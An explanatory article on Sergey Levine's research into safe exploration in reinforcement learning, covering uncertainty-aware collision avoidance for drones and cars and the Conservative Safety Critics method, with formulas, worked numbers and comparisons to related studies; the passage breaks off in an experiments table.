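# Sergey Levine's work on uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning and safe exploration

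## Why a learning robot must sometimes fail, and what can be limited

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for what happens, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score well. A bad attempt by a physical robot can break the machine or hurt someone, whereas one in a computer game only wastes time. Safe exploration is the study of how to gather the experience that learning needs while limiting harmful failures during training.

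Sergey Levine, a robotics and machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop two methods for safe exploration. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes how a drone and a radio-controlled car learned to avoid obstacles with a planner that slowed them down wherever their collision predictor was unsure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) describes a method that trains a network to overestimate the chance of failure and uses its estimates to screen a robot's actions.

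### Learning to fly around a pillar

One example, close to an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran, can explain most of the vocabulary. A drone has to fly forward through a room with a pillar in the middle, and it can see the pillar only through its camera. Every half second, the drone takes a picture and receives a new velocity command. The policy is the rule that picks the command. It is usually a neural network, and before training its outputs are close to arbitrary. The state is the full physical situation at one moment, including the drone's position and speed and the pillar's location. The dynamics are the laws that determine the next state from the current state and the command.

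The designer expresses the task as a reward to maximise or, with the sign reversed, a cost to minimise. Here the cost might rise a little when the drone flies too slowly and jump when it hits the pillar. An episode is one attempt, from take-off to a crash or a time limit. After each batch of episodes, the learning algorithm uses the recorded data to improve the policy, or a predictive model that a planner uses to choose commands.

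### Why some failures are unavoidable

An untrained network cannot connect a dark vertical band in the camera image with a crash. It has to learn the connection from data, and the data contain it only if the drone has hit something. If the drone never hits anything, every recorded episode is labeled "no collision". A network that predicts "no collision" for every image and every command then fits the data perfectly, even though it would let the drone fly into a pillar.

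Kahn and colleagues started from the dilemma that a robot must experience collisions to learn to avoid them, because it learns the outcome of an action only by executing it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent must fail a few times if the environment supplies only a yes-or-no failure signal and the agent learns purely from its own attempts.

The rarer a failure is, the longer it takes to appear. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, using a set of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. Their strictest procedure tries the machines at random and removes each one the first time it causes damage. It never removes a safe machine, and each unsafe machine causes exactly one damaging event. But if a machine causes damage with probability μ on each pull, it takes 1/μ pulls on average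 to detect. A machine that fails half the time takes two pulls, and one that fails once in a hundred takes a hundred.

The expected number of pulls on unsafe machines stays below a fixed total, the sum of 1/μ over all of them, however long the process runs. The losses from searching for the *best* machine have no such limit, because ranking machines by average payout takes ever more samples, while a single failure shows that a machine can do damage. This limit helps robots less. The effects of their bad actions often appear late, since a fast drone may be unable to avoid the pillar well before it hits it, and Castellano and colleagues found that such delays increase the exposure to unsafe events. Camera images also hardly ever repeat, so the robot can't rule out unsafe situations one by one from a finite list, and has to generalise from a handful of crashes to scenes it has never recorded.

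Ordinary reinforcement learning is not designed to limit failures during training. In a test reported in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a strong standard algorithm spent roughly 50,000 time steps on grass, which counted as unsafe ground, before its average score reached the maximum. The reward was not designed to discourage this, so the figure reflects default behaviour and is little guide to what a careful algorithm could achieve. The competing methods took no unsafe steps in training because they trained entirely inside a learned simulator.

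Simulation helps, but it does not remove the problem for a robot that eventually has to work in a real room. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that small differences between training and testing conditions can disrupt neural-network policies, and that such differences always exist between a simulator and a physical machine.

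### Limiting how bad failures are, or how often they happen

If a robot cannot train without failures, its designer can still limit the harm that each one does. A drone learns much the same thing about where a pillar is from hitting it at walking pace as from hitting it at full speed, but only the fast crash destroys the drone. In their 2017 paper, Kahn and colleagues therefore made the penalty for a collision grow with speed, so that the robot would have its early crashes at low speed and fly faster as its predictions became reliable.

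The 2021 paper instead limits how often the robot fails, by trying to keep the probability of any failure low. Bharadhwaj and colleagues treated failure as all or nothing, such as whether a walking robot has fallen or a block has toppled. Their signal doesn't measure how hard the robot fell, so the method can't distinguish a soft fall from a hard one.

Limiting how severe failures are does not limit how often they happen, or the reverse. A drone that gently bumps a pillar in every one of a hundred episodes stays within a limit on severity. A quadruped that falls in one episode out of a hundred stays within a tight limit on frequency, even if that fall breaks a leg. Which limit to choose depends on whether the failure has a harmless version. Collisions do, because their damage depends on speed, which the robot controls. It is harder to think of a harmless fall for a heavy legged robot.

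The frequency limit has a standard mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual model behind reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and dynamics in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second quantity to be tallied alongside the reward, and a ceiling on it. In the setting of Bharadhwaj and colleagues the problem is

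$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} C(s_t)\Big]=P_{\pi}(\text{failure})\le\chi .$$

Here π is the policy, R is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, C is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. Because a failure ends the episode, the sum of C over one episode is either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of failure. The designer chooses the failure limit χ, which is the highest probability allowed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set it to 0.03 in their main comparisons, which allows three failures per hundred episodes on average. A fixed χ limits the failure rate but not the total number of failures, so a thousand episodes at that setting may still contain about thirty.

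The idea is older than deep learning. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) defined risk as the probability of entering an "error state", looked for policies that kept this risk below a user-set threshold, and applied the method to a feed tank for a distillation column. But *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that an agent that estimates risk this way has to visit the error states repeatedly, and its examples include helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies.

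A simpler approach would be to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the robot fails. But the designer then has to guess how heavily to weigh a crash against task performance, and the robot may still learn behavior that causes crashes if it earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a violation can be rare but catastrophic, and that a smooth numerical penalty may not be able to represent it.

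The formula does not specify when the constraint has to hold. Some earlier methods produced a policy that satisfied it at the end of training but did not limit failures during training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues required every policy the robot runs while learning to stay within χ, which turns a constrained optimisation problem into a safe exploration problem.

Some researchers object to having a χ at all. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), any ceiling above zero permits violations and encodes an arbitrary notion of "acceptable risk", so the ceiling should be zero where a violation means a wrecked robot or a car accident. This is persuasive as a standard for a finished policy, but the dilemma returns during training, because an agent with only a failure signal will have failures whatever ceiling the designer sets. Choosing χ is also difficult in practice. In the same paper, the amount of violation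 that learning required ranged from well below 1 on some tasks to around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, in units of the cost signal, so a ceiling that suits one robot may be useless for another.

### Why earlier safe-control methods did not fit

All of this concerns an agent that starts with only the failure signal. A robot with enough advance knowledge can learn without failing, as control researchers had demonstrated.

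Fisac and colleagues assumed an approximate model of a vehicle's motion, a bound on the model's error, and a map of the forbidden states. They used these to compute a safe region and a controller that could keep the vehicle inside it. The learning algorithm may do anything within the region until the vehicle reaches the boundary, where the safe controller takes over. A small quadrotor learned this way to follow a vertical path close to the ground without ever crashing. But the guarantee depends on how good the model is. When the experimenters switched on a fan, whose wind the model did not cover, the vehicle could hit the ground unless an additional check detected the mismatch and made it retreat.

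Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, started with a policy that stabilised the system within a small region, then enlarged the region using data collected inside it. Their simulated pendulum never fell over during learning. They noted that this kind of safe learning is impossible without further assumptions, because if the dynamics contain abrupt jumps, a slight change of policy can change the behaviour drastically. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, required every plan to preserve a route back to a safe region, where a backup controller could hold the system indefinitely. For a car, the backup controller might simply keep it moving slowly in the middle of its lane. They acknowledged that such a region and controller are difficult to find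 for systems in general.

A less formal alternative is to predict failures and react to them. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, flew a drone through a forest while a network scored each camera image for the risk that the vision system would misjudge it. A score above 0.5 triggered emergency manoeuvres that the team had designed by hand for a few known types of failure. Kahn and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach. A predictor trained on past failures gives no meaningful output for a completely new scene, and may well classify a dangerous one as safe. The approach also requires someone to design the emergency manoeuvres.

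In the pillar example, the drone's flight mechanics are reasonably well understood, and Kahn and colleagues relied on that. But nobody can tell the robot in advance where the pillar is. It has to infer the location from raw images, so there is no map of forbidden states from which to compute a safe region. Computing such a region also takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not assume known dynamics either. Their simulated tasks included an arm pushing a block that could topple and a quadruped learning to walk, and the learner received no model, safe region or backup controller.

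Fisac and colleagues would reply that a robot's designer always knows something about its dynamics and should use that knowledge. For many machines that is good advice. A method that doesn't use such knowledge applies more widely but leads to failures, so the size and number of those failures matter a great deal in judging the two papers.

### Safe exploration as an AI safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems related to accidents in advanced AI. It groups safe exploration with distributional shift, in which a system meets inputs unlike its training data, because both produce bad behaviour during learning. The other three problems stem from objectives that are wrong or impractical to evaluate often.

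Levine connected uncertainty estimation to AI safety in a 2017 funding proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, written with Anca Dragan, a Berkeley colleague who studies how robots interact with people. Their main concern was wrong objectives. They argued that the number of ways to misinterpret a simple reward grows quickly with the complexity of the environment, so many problems will stay hidden until somebody looks for them in realistic conditions. They proposed to look for these problems in real robots that keep learning throughout their working lives, and to test remedies on the same robots. Uncertainty estimation for reinforcement learning was first on their list of remedies, and they cited the collision-avoidance paper, then under review, as Levine's prior work on it.

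The citation fits only loosely. A drone that hits a pillar because its predictor has never encountered one has a good objective but a bad prediction, so it belongs in the half of Amodei and colleagues' list that isn't about bad objectives. The stronger link is the plan for lifelong learning. A robot that never stops learning is always in training, so once it is deployed, its exploratory failures happen among people instead of in a laboratory.

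Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded the plan under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* lists two gifts totalling $1,450,016, awarded in October 2017 for four years of work by the two professors and four graduate students. The gifts came too late to fund the collision paper.

In a March 2023 podcast interview with the AI company Imbue, *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley*, Levine imagined leaving a robot in someone's home for three days to practise cleaning the dishes. With an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, he said, it would probably wave its arm around, break the window, then the dishes, then itself, and spend the remaining time sitting in the wreckage. He added that lesser mishaps are useful, because a robot that drops something can learn to pick it up, and one that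 spills something can learn to use a sponge. In his view, research on this is hard to pursue because it falls between the design of better learning algorithms and the design of better controllers.

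## Predicting collisions and slowing down when the prediction is uncertain

To keep a robot's early crashes at low speed, its planner needs to estimate how likely a crash is and how reliable that estimate is. Kahn and colleagues used small neural networks for both. Each network takes a camera image and a short sequence of velocity commands, and outputs a number that rises with the chance of a collision while the robot carries out those commands.

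### Training the collision predictor

The method repeats a loop of driving and training:

1. The robot makes a batch of short runs with its current planner and records the images, the commands and any collisions.
2. The software adds the new runs to all the earlier ones and cuts them into stretches as long as the planning horizon, which was 1.5 seconds for the real drone.
3. Each stretch gets the label 1 if a collision happened within it and 0 if not.
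4. Several networks train on resampled copies of the labelled stretches.
5. The planner switches to the new networks, and the robot starts the next batch.

A bootstrap ensemble is a set of networks, each trained from its own random starting weights on its own resampled copy of the dataset. To make a copy, the software draws stretches of data at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the copy is as large as the original. Some stretches then appear several times, and roughly a third are missing. The networks give similar outputs for scenes that resemble many training examples, but for unfamiliar scenes their outputs differ more because each network extrapolates differently. The standard deviation of the outputs serves as the measure of model uncertainty.

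Kahn and colleagues rejected the alternative of training a single network to output a variance along with its prediction, because the network would learn the variance from the training data too. It could learn how noisy familiar situations are, but nothing would train it to output a high variance for a scene unlike any in the data.

Every extra network takes time to train and run, so the real robots used only five. Dropout adds variation with little extra computation. During training, it sets each unit of a network to zero with a fixed probability, which makes the units less dependent on one another. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Kahn and colleagues left it on so that running the same network several times would give different outputs. They warned that a small ensemble often gives inaccurate estimates and that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty. They combined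 the two methods by pooling the outputs of all networks and all dropout patterns.

### From disagreement to speed

Let f be a network's raw output, E[f] its average over the pooled outputs and sd[f] their standard deviation. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The risk-averse collision estimate is

$$\widetilde{P}=L\big(\mathbb{E}[f]+\lambda_{\text{STD}}\,\mathrm{sd}[f]\big),$$

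where the user sets λ_STD, a number that is zero or positive. At zero, the planner ignores uncertainty. The planner then minimises

$$\text{task cost}+\widetilde{P}\cdot\lambda_{\text{COLL}}\,v^{2},$$

where v is the robot's speed and λ_COLL sets how much collisions matter compared with the task. Squaring the speed makes the penalty grow in the same way as the energy of an impact.

Some illustrative numbers show the effect. Suppose the drone should fly at 1.6 m/s, the task cost is the gap between its actual and desired speed, and λ_COLL is 1. In an unfamiliar room, the outputs average −3 with a standard deviation of 2. With λ_STD = 0, the collision estimate is L(−3), or about 0.05. With λ_STD = 2, it is L(−3 + 4) = L(1), or about 0.73. For a given estimate P, the planner minimises

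$$|1.6-v|+P\,v^{2}.$$

The best speed is 1/(2P) or 1.6 m/s, whichever is lower, so in this example the drone slows down only once P exceeds 0.31. It flies at the full 1.6 m/s when the estimate is 0.05 and at about 0.68 m/s when the estimate is 0.73. At λ_STD = 1 the estimate would be 0.27, still low enough for full speed.

The example holds P fixed while the speed varies. The real planner estimates P separately for each of 190 straight paths at different angles and speeds, so the drone can respond to a high estimate by turning as well as by slowing down. It executes the first command of the best-scoring path, takes a new image and scores all the paths again. This is model predictive control with a fixed set of candidate paths.

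The formula uses the standard deviation of the networks' outputs before the logistic function is applied, because that function is almost flat near 0 and 1. Suppose three networks output −8, −6 and −4. Their standard deviation is 2, and with λ_STD = 2 the risk-averse estimate is L(−2), or 0.12. If the outputs were converted to probabilities first, they would become 0.0003, 0.002 and 0.018. Their standard deviation would be about 0.01, and adding twice that to their average would give less than 0.03. The networks' disagreement would almost vanish when they predict safety, which is when a mistake leads to a high-speed crash.

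### Testing uncertainty against plain caution

In simulation, a drone had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a cylinder with a radius of 0.2 m, using greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Each experiment had 20 iterations of 20 runs and an ensemble of 50 networks, and Kahn and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. With λ_STD = 0, the drone ended up close to the target speed but had fast collisions while learning. Higher values of λ_STD led to fewer and slower collisions, but they also slowed learning, and at large values the drone never reached its best performance.

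Anything that makes a drone fly more slowly will reduce fast crashes, whether or not it measures uncertainty. To check for this effect, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread term with a constant, which adds the same caution everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and worsened performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone did its task badly. This is expected because adding 100 before the logistic function pushes practically every collision estimate to 1, so the planner can no longer distinguish open space from a pillar. They tested nothing between 10 and 100, so a well-chosen constant might have done better than these four.

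Raising the collision cost λ_COLL while ignoring uncertainty did not reduce collisions either. This is probably because the cost multiplies the estimated collision probability, so it has little effect where an overconfident network's estimate is near zero. The two controls are the paper's best evidence that the spread carries information about where the danger is, although they cover only one simple simulated task.

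### Tests on a drone and a car

The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 m/s. It started with data from six flights by a human pilot, four successful and two ending in crashes. It then trained for five iterations, with five runs from each of four starting positions. Kahn and colleagues ran the whole experiment five times at each setting. With λ_STD = 2 the drone had substantially fewer collisions than with λ_STD = 0, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to speed up and its final performance was worse.

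A pilot took over the drone whenever a crash looked imminent, and the algorithm counted every takeover as a collision. The results therefore depend partly on the pilot's judgement. If the pilot stepped in sooner when the drone was flying fast, the version without uncertainty would look more dangerous than it was.

The radio-controlled car was allowed to crash at full speed, and switches on its front detected collisions. It had no demonstrations to learn from, and its task was to drive at 1.2 m/s in any direction. Each experiment took about 15 minutes of driving over ten iterations, and Kahn and colleagues ran only two per setting. The version that accounted for uncertainty (λ_STD = 1) had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than the version that did not (λ_STD = 0). After training, both completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision. Accounting for uncertainty may have reduced high-speed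 crashes during training, but it did not make the trained car better at avoiding obstacles.

Two repeats are too few to separate a 13% difference from luck. If the car that didn't account for uncertainty had 100 fast crashes, 13% fewer would be 87, and chance alone commonly makes two such counts differ by about 14. Runs within one experiment also share the same data and networks, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs. The drone experiment had five repeats and a larger difference, so its result is more convincing, at least about the direction of the effect. But we can't estimate how often a rare, severe crash would happen from a few hundred runs around one obstacle.

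### Overconfidence and overcaution

Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that the method can fail in two opposite ways. If all the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the standard deviation of their predictions is low and the robot drives into the obstacle at speed. If the standard deviation stays high even in places the robot has visited many times, crashes are rare but the average speed levels off below the target.

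The Bebop's poor final performance may be due to overcaution. Kahn and colleagues suggested that it may also be because the planner does not explicitly search for better strategies and can get stuck with a mediocre one. The two problems may reinforce each other. A drone that always flies slowly collects no data on fast flight, so nothing trains the networks to agree on what fast commands lead to. Tuning λ_STD could help, but testing each value on a real robot causes more crashes.

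Too much caution can hurt performance in driving too. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated car that generates 128 candidate paths at a time and brakes when their speeds vary too much. The candidates come from one generative model, so their spread is not quite the same as disagreement between networks. On one benchmark, braking raised the driving score by 1.7%. On another, with denser traffic, it reduced collisions with other vehicles from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the overall score did not improve because the car ran out of time more often.

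### Extending the method to pedestrians

Slowing down is a good response to a pillar but may not be safe around moving people and vehicles. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, noted that a car stopping on a highway can cause an accident. They extended the 2017 method to moving pedestrians, in simulation only, and removed the link between uncertainty and speed. Their robot chose among 11 headings, with a penalty for uncertain ones, so it steered away from unfamiliar obstacles.

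Five LSTM networks, each run 20 times with dropout, predicted the probability of a collision for each heading. LSTMs process sequences, so they can use a pedestrian's recent movements. Lütjens and colleagues calculated the variance of the probabilities themselves, so their measure is susceptible to the flattening that the 2017 formula avoids.

They also changed the penalty during training. It started out negative, which encouraged exploration by rewarding uncertain actions, and later became positive. When an obstacle stood close to the starting point, a constant penalty left the robot stuck with a policy that collided in 80% of runs, while the changing penalty led to a better policy. This addresses the lack of exploration in the 2017 method, but it sends the robot towards uncertain situations while its predictions are still poor. That is harmless in simulation, but on a real robot it risks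 the collisions the method is meant to prevent.

After training, Lütjens and colleagues degraded the robot's observations in four ways. Uncertainty rose each time, from 0.36 under normal conditions to 0.82 with sensor noise and 2.41 when the robot could not observe the pedestrian's position. The robot collided less often than a version without the penalty in three of the four cases, and about equally often when observations were dropped at random. But uncertainty did not rise significantly when they trained the robot with cooperative pedestrians and tested it with uncooperative ones, the kind of situation that had motivated the work. They suggested that the new behaviour may have been too similar to the training data, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines at a distance, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty.

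### How well ensembles and dropout flag unfamiliar inputs

Ensembles remained in use after 2017. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble baseline, and some recent methods combine ensembles with a learned estimate of failure risk. All of these ensembles rely on their members' predictions differing more when the input is unfamiliar.

Levine's own group ran the most direct test for collision avoidance. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) trained predictors on about 53,000 short motions of a radio-controlled car in one building and tested them on data from another. The car asked for human help when its predicted time to a collision, minus a multiple of the standard deviation, fell below two seconds. The test assumed that help always prevented the crash. A single network without dropout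 produces no spread of predictions, so it used a fixed safety margin, and this test therefore also compares uncertainty with uniform caution. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself for 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Predictor | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, fixed margin | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |

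The ensemble did best throughout, and its advantage grew as the car drove with less help. It still missed about a third of the crashes at 90% autonomy. Dropout did worse than a single network at 50% autonomy and only somewhat better at 90%.

McAllister and colleagues also tested a detector that triggered a request for help whenever an image looked unusual. It averted only 7.6% of crashes at 90% autonomy, because images can look unusual for reasons unrelated to collisions, such as a new ceiling colour. Their own method used a generative model to redraw each unfamiliar image several times in the style of the training images, then passed the redrawn versions to the predictor. This raised the ensemble's score by one or two percentage points at most levels of autonomy, but lowered it slightly at 90%.

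In newer image benchmarks reported in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), an ensemble also clearly outperformed a single network at recognising images far from the training data. The single network was still highly competitive at identifying its own likely mistakes on familiar kinds of images.

Results from reinforcement learning are weaker. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) added nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise and a stuck engine, to a simulated lunar lander. They scored each detector on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Disagreement within a bootstrap ensemble scored 0.72 on average. When the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of abnormal time steps, it also flagged 64% of normal ones. In a planner like the 2017 one, false alarms at that rate would keep the robot slow most of the time. The best detector scored 0.87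 by comparing predictions with what happened next, but a collision planner has to choose a speed before the outcome is known.

Comparisons between ensembles and dropout conflict. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, used a real surgical robot to move animal tissue. A five-network ensemble succeeded in all 20 familiar trials, while a dropout version failed all ten of its own. They used dropout rates of 25% or more, compared with 5% on Kahn's robots, so the failure may be weak evidence about small amounts of dropout. The ensemble's raw variance hardly separated successes from failures, but the change in variance from one time step to the next separated them well. This finding is more serious for the 2017 formula.

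*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. An ensemble of ten networks predicted more accurately than dropout with learned rates, but its error bands were far too narrow. The dropout network's bands covered the true results, and it took a tenth as much computation to train. The better method evidently depends on the task and the settings, so a designer has to test the uncertainty estimates on the robot in question.

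Early in training, the choice of uncertainty estimate may matter little. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) trained networks to recognise human activities from growing amounts of data. Below an accuracy threshold, which ranged from about 33% to 70% across three datasets, uncertainty was a weak and unstable indicator of which predictions were wrong. Above it, dropout, three-network ensembles and a single network's own confidence led to almost the same decisions about when a robot should act. A robot that is just starting to explore is probably below that threshold. The 2017 method offers some protection at this stage, because widespread disagreement among its networks keeps the robot slow. The danger is greater when the networks have had just enough training data to agree on a wrong prediction.

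One way to reduce this risk is to penalise overconfidence during training. Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (*Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, 2026) combined three networks with 20 dropout passes each to predict where a four-legged robot's feet would land, and added a penalty whenever the estimated variance was smaller than the squared error. The networks trained only on flat ground, yet their uncertainty rose on raised boards and ramps. A planner that avoided uncertain terrain predicted the robot's stability better than planners that used only the terrain's shape, with 37% lower average error in simulation. But the penalty works only on errors in the training data, so Kahn and colleagues' objection to learned variances still applies to scenes far outside that data.

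## Training a critic to overestimate the risk of failure

Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), the method from the 2021 paper, is meant to make failures rarer. It uses a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that the robot will fail later in the episode if it takes a given action now. CSC trains a single critic and pushes its risk estimates upwards, whereas the 2017 method measures disagreement between several networks.

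### One round of training

Bharadhwaj and colleagues repeat a cycle of five steps:

1. The robot runs a batch of episodes. At each time step the policy proposes actions, the critic estimates their risk, and the robot carries out one with a low estimate.
2. The software stores the state, the action, the next state, the reward and a 1 or 0 for failure in a replay buffer, a growing record from which it draws training examples.
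3. The critic trains on examples from the buffer.
4. The policy shifts towards actions with high reward and low estimated risk, within a limit on how far it may move in one update.
5. The software raises the weight on risk if the robot has failed too often, and lowers it if the robot has stayed below the limit.

The paper's pseudocode updates the policy just before the critic, which should make little difference over many rounds.

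### How the critic learns to overestimate

Most recorded actions aren't immediately followed by a failure, so the critic has to learn which earlier actions led to each failure. If the robot failed right after an action, the training target for that action is 1. Otherwise the target is the critic's estimate for the next state and the policy's next action, multiplied by a discount factor γ of 0.99. A failure that is certain to happen 100 steps ahead therefore counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37.

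These targets depend on estimates for actions that the current policy would take, and the buffer may contain few examples of them. The same problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying anything itself. Errors make some actions missing from the data look better than they are, and the policy then favours those actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which Levine co-authored, added a penalty that lowers the estimated reward of actions the policy favours and raises that of recorded actions. With a large enough penalty, the policy's estimated value stays below its true value. The penalty can also make estimates too pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses this with a method that learns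 from longer stretches of each recorded trajectory.

A safety critic does harm when it estimates danger too low, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty. Their critic Q_C minimises

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where D is the replay buffer, π the current policy, y the training target and α the weight on conservatism. The first term has a minus sign, so minimising it raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose. The second term lowers the estimated risk of the actions in the buffer. The squared term keeps the estimates close to their targets.

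The combined effect is easiest to see if the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q_C(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where β(a|s) is the share of recorded actions in state s that were action a. The critic adds risk to an action that the policy chooses more often than the data do, and subtracts risk from one that it chooses less often.

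Suppose a walking robot took short steps in 80% of the recorded cases and long steps in 20%, while its current policy picks each half the time. Both step types have a target of 0.10, and α is 0.05. The estimate for long steps rises to 0.175, and the estimate for short steps falls to about 0.081. The average over the policy's choices is 0.128, above the target as intended.

However, the estimate for short steps is now too low. Kumar and colleagues proved their bound for the policy's average value and noted that it may fail for individual actions. The reversed penalty likewise overestimates danger on average but can underestimate it for actions that are common in the data. This matters for CSC because the robot chooses between individual actions and prefers those with low estimates. Its chosen actions are added to the buffer and become common in the data, so the penalty lowers their estimates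 further.

### Screening each action

CSC compares the critic's estimate for each proposed action with the threshold

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V),$$

where χ is the failure limit and V̂ is the share of episodes that ended in failure in the previous round. The table shows the result for γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03.

| Recent failure rate | Threshold ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 |
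| 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.0007 |

The first round has no earlier failure rate, so the algorithm sets V̂ equal to χ and starts with a threshold of 0. When the recent failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, and no valid probability can be that low.

Even when the threshold is positive, it is strict. The designer accepts failure in 3% of episodes, but after a round without failures an action is allowed only if its estimated risk is 0.03% or less. The formula comes from a limit on an action's advantage, which is how much riskier the action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues apply that limit to the action's whole estimated risk, which is at least as large as its advantage. Suppose the recent failure rate is 2% and the robot has a 2% chance of falling 100 steps from now. An accurate critic would estimate the risk at about 0.7%, roughly 70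 times the threshold of 0.01%.

The software draws at most 100 actions, because the robot could otherwise wait forever for one to pass. As the paper's text describes the rule, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimated risk among those that pass, or among all the drawn actions if none pass. If any action passes, the one with the lowest estimate does too, so the robot takes that action in both cases and the threshold has no effect on its choice. In the pseudocode, the robot instead executes the first action that passes, which would make the threshold matter. Anyone who reimplements CSC has to choose between the two rules.

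*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, a similar method developed at the same time, in which the threshold does affect the choice of action. SQRL removes the actions that fail the check, then samples from the rest according to the policy's preferences. It takes the safest action only if none pass. In a simulated navigation task with random disturbances, a threshold of 0.05 made the agent walk around two lava pits, while a threshold of 0.2 let it cross the narrow bridge between them. Unlike CSC, SQRL requires a practice stage, where it trains its critic, without deliberate overestimation, in a setting where failures are tolerable before moving to the real task. A simulated quadruped that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, roughly a third as often as one without the critic.

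### Updating the policy and the weight on risk

The policy update in CSC weighs reward against danger. For each action it uses

$$A_R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\hat A_C(s,a),$$

where A_R is the action's advantage in reward, Â_C is its advantage in estimated risk, and λ is an adjustable penalty weight. With γ = 0.99, the update multiplies λ by 100.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in each update. The failure rate and the training data come from the old policy, so they may contain little information about the situations a very different policy would lead the robot into. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. Its average over the visited states must stay below δ = 0.01. For a single motor command with a bell-shaped distribution of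 fixed width, this lets the centre move by about 0.14 standard deviations per update. If a step is too large, the software shrinks it repeatedly, up to 20 times, and keeps the old policy if that fails.

The weight λ should rise when the expected failure rate exceeds χ and fall, though never below zero, when the rate is lower. Suppose the robot failed in 10% of recent episodes, χ is 0.03 and the average risk advantage is zero. At the paper's learning rate of 0.04, λ rises by 0.04 × 0.07 = 0.0028, which adds 0.28 to the weight on danger in the policy update. The formula in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign and would lower λ after too many failures. The sign is probably a misprint, since it contradicts the optimisation problem from which the formula is derived, but copying it would reward the robot for failing.

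### Experiments on five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC only in simulation, with four random seeds per task and episodes of 500 time steps.

| Task | Failure |
|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze with traps | 25 time steps spent inside traps |
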